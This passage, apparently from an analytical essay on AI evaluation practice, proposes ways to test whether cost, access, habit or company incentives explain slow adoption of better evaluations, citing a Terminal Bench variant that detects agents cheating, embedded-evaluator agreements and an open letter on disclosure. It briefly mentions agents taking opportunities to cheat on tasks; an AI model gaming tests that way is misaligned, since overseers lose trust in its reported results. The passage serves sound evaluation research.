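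*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which appeared in August 2026, offers a way to test whether cost explains the delay. It is a version of Terminal Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, with added opportunities to cheat and a program that can detect when an agent takes one. Anyone can download the tasks. A team that already runs the original has the setup it needs, and the new version should cost about the same to run. If such teams adopt it within a few months, that would support the cost explanation. If they keep reporting only how many tasks the agent solved, cost can't be the reason. Incentives still could be, since companies like to advertise how many tasks their agent solved but not how often it cheated.

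Better access for outsiders will provide another way to compare lack of access with habit as explanations. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would let independent evaluators work inside their organizations. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. If assessors use the new access to examine how a company monitors its own agents, poor access was probably holding them back, but if they mostly run their existing tests on earlier versions of a model, habit is a better explanation.

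That comparison will work only if the assessors publish what they did. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other practitioners ask evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the access they had. Company incentives are harder to check from outside. A team that skips a test because it might delay a release leaves the same public record as a team that never thought of the test, so it would take internal records or candid former employees to tell them apart.
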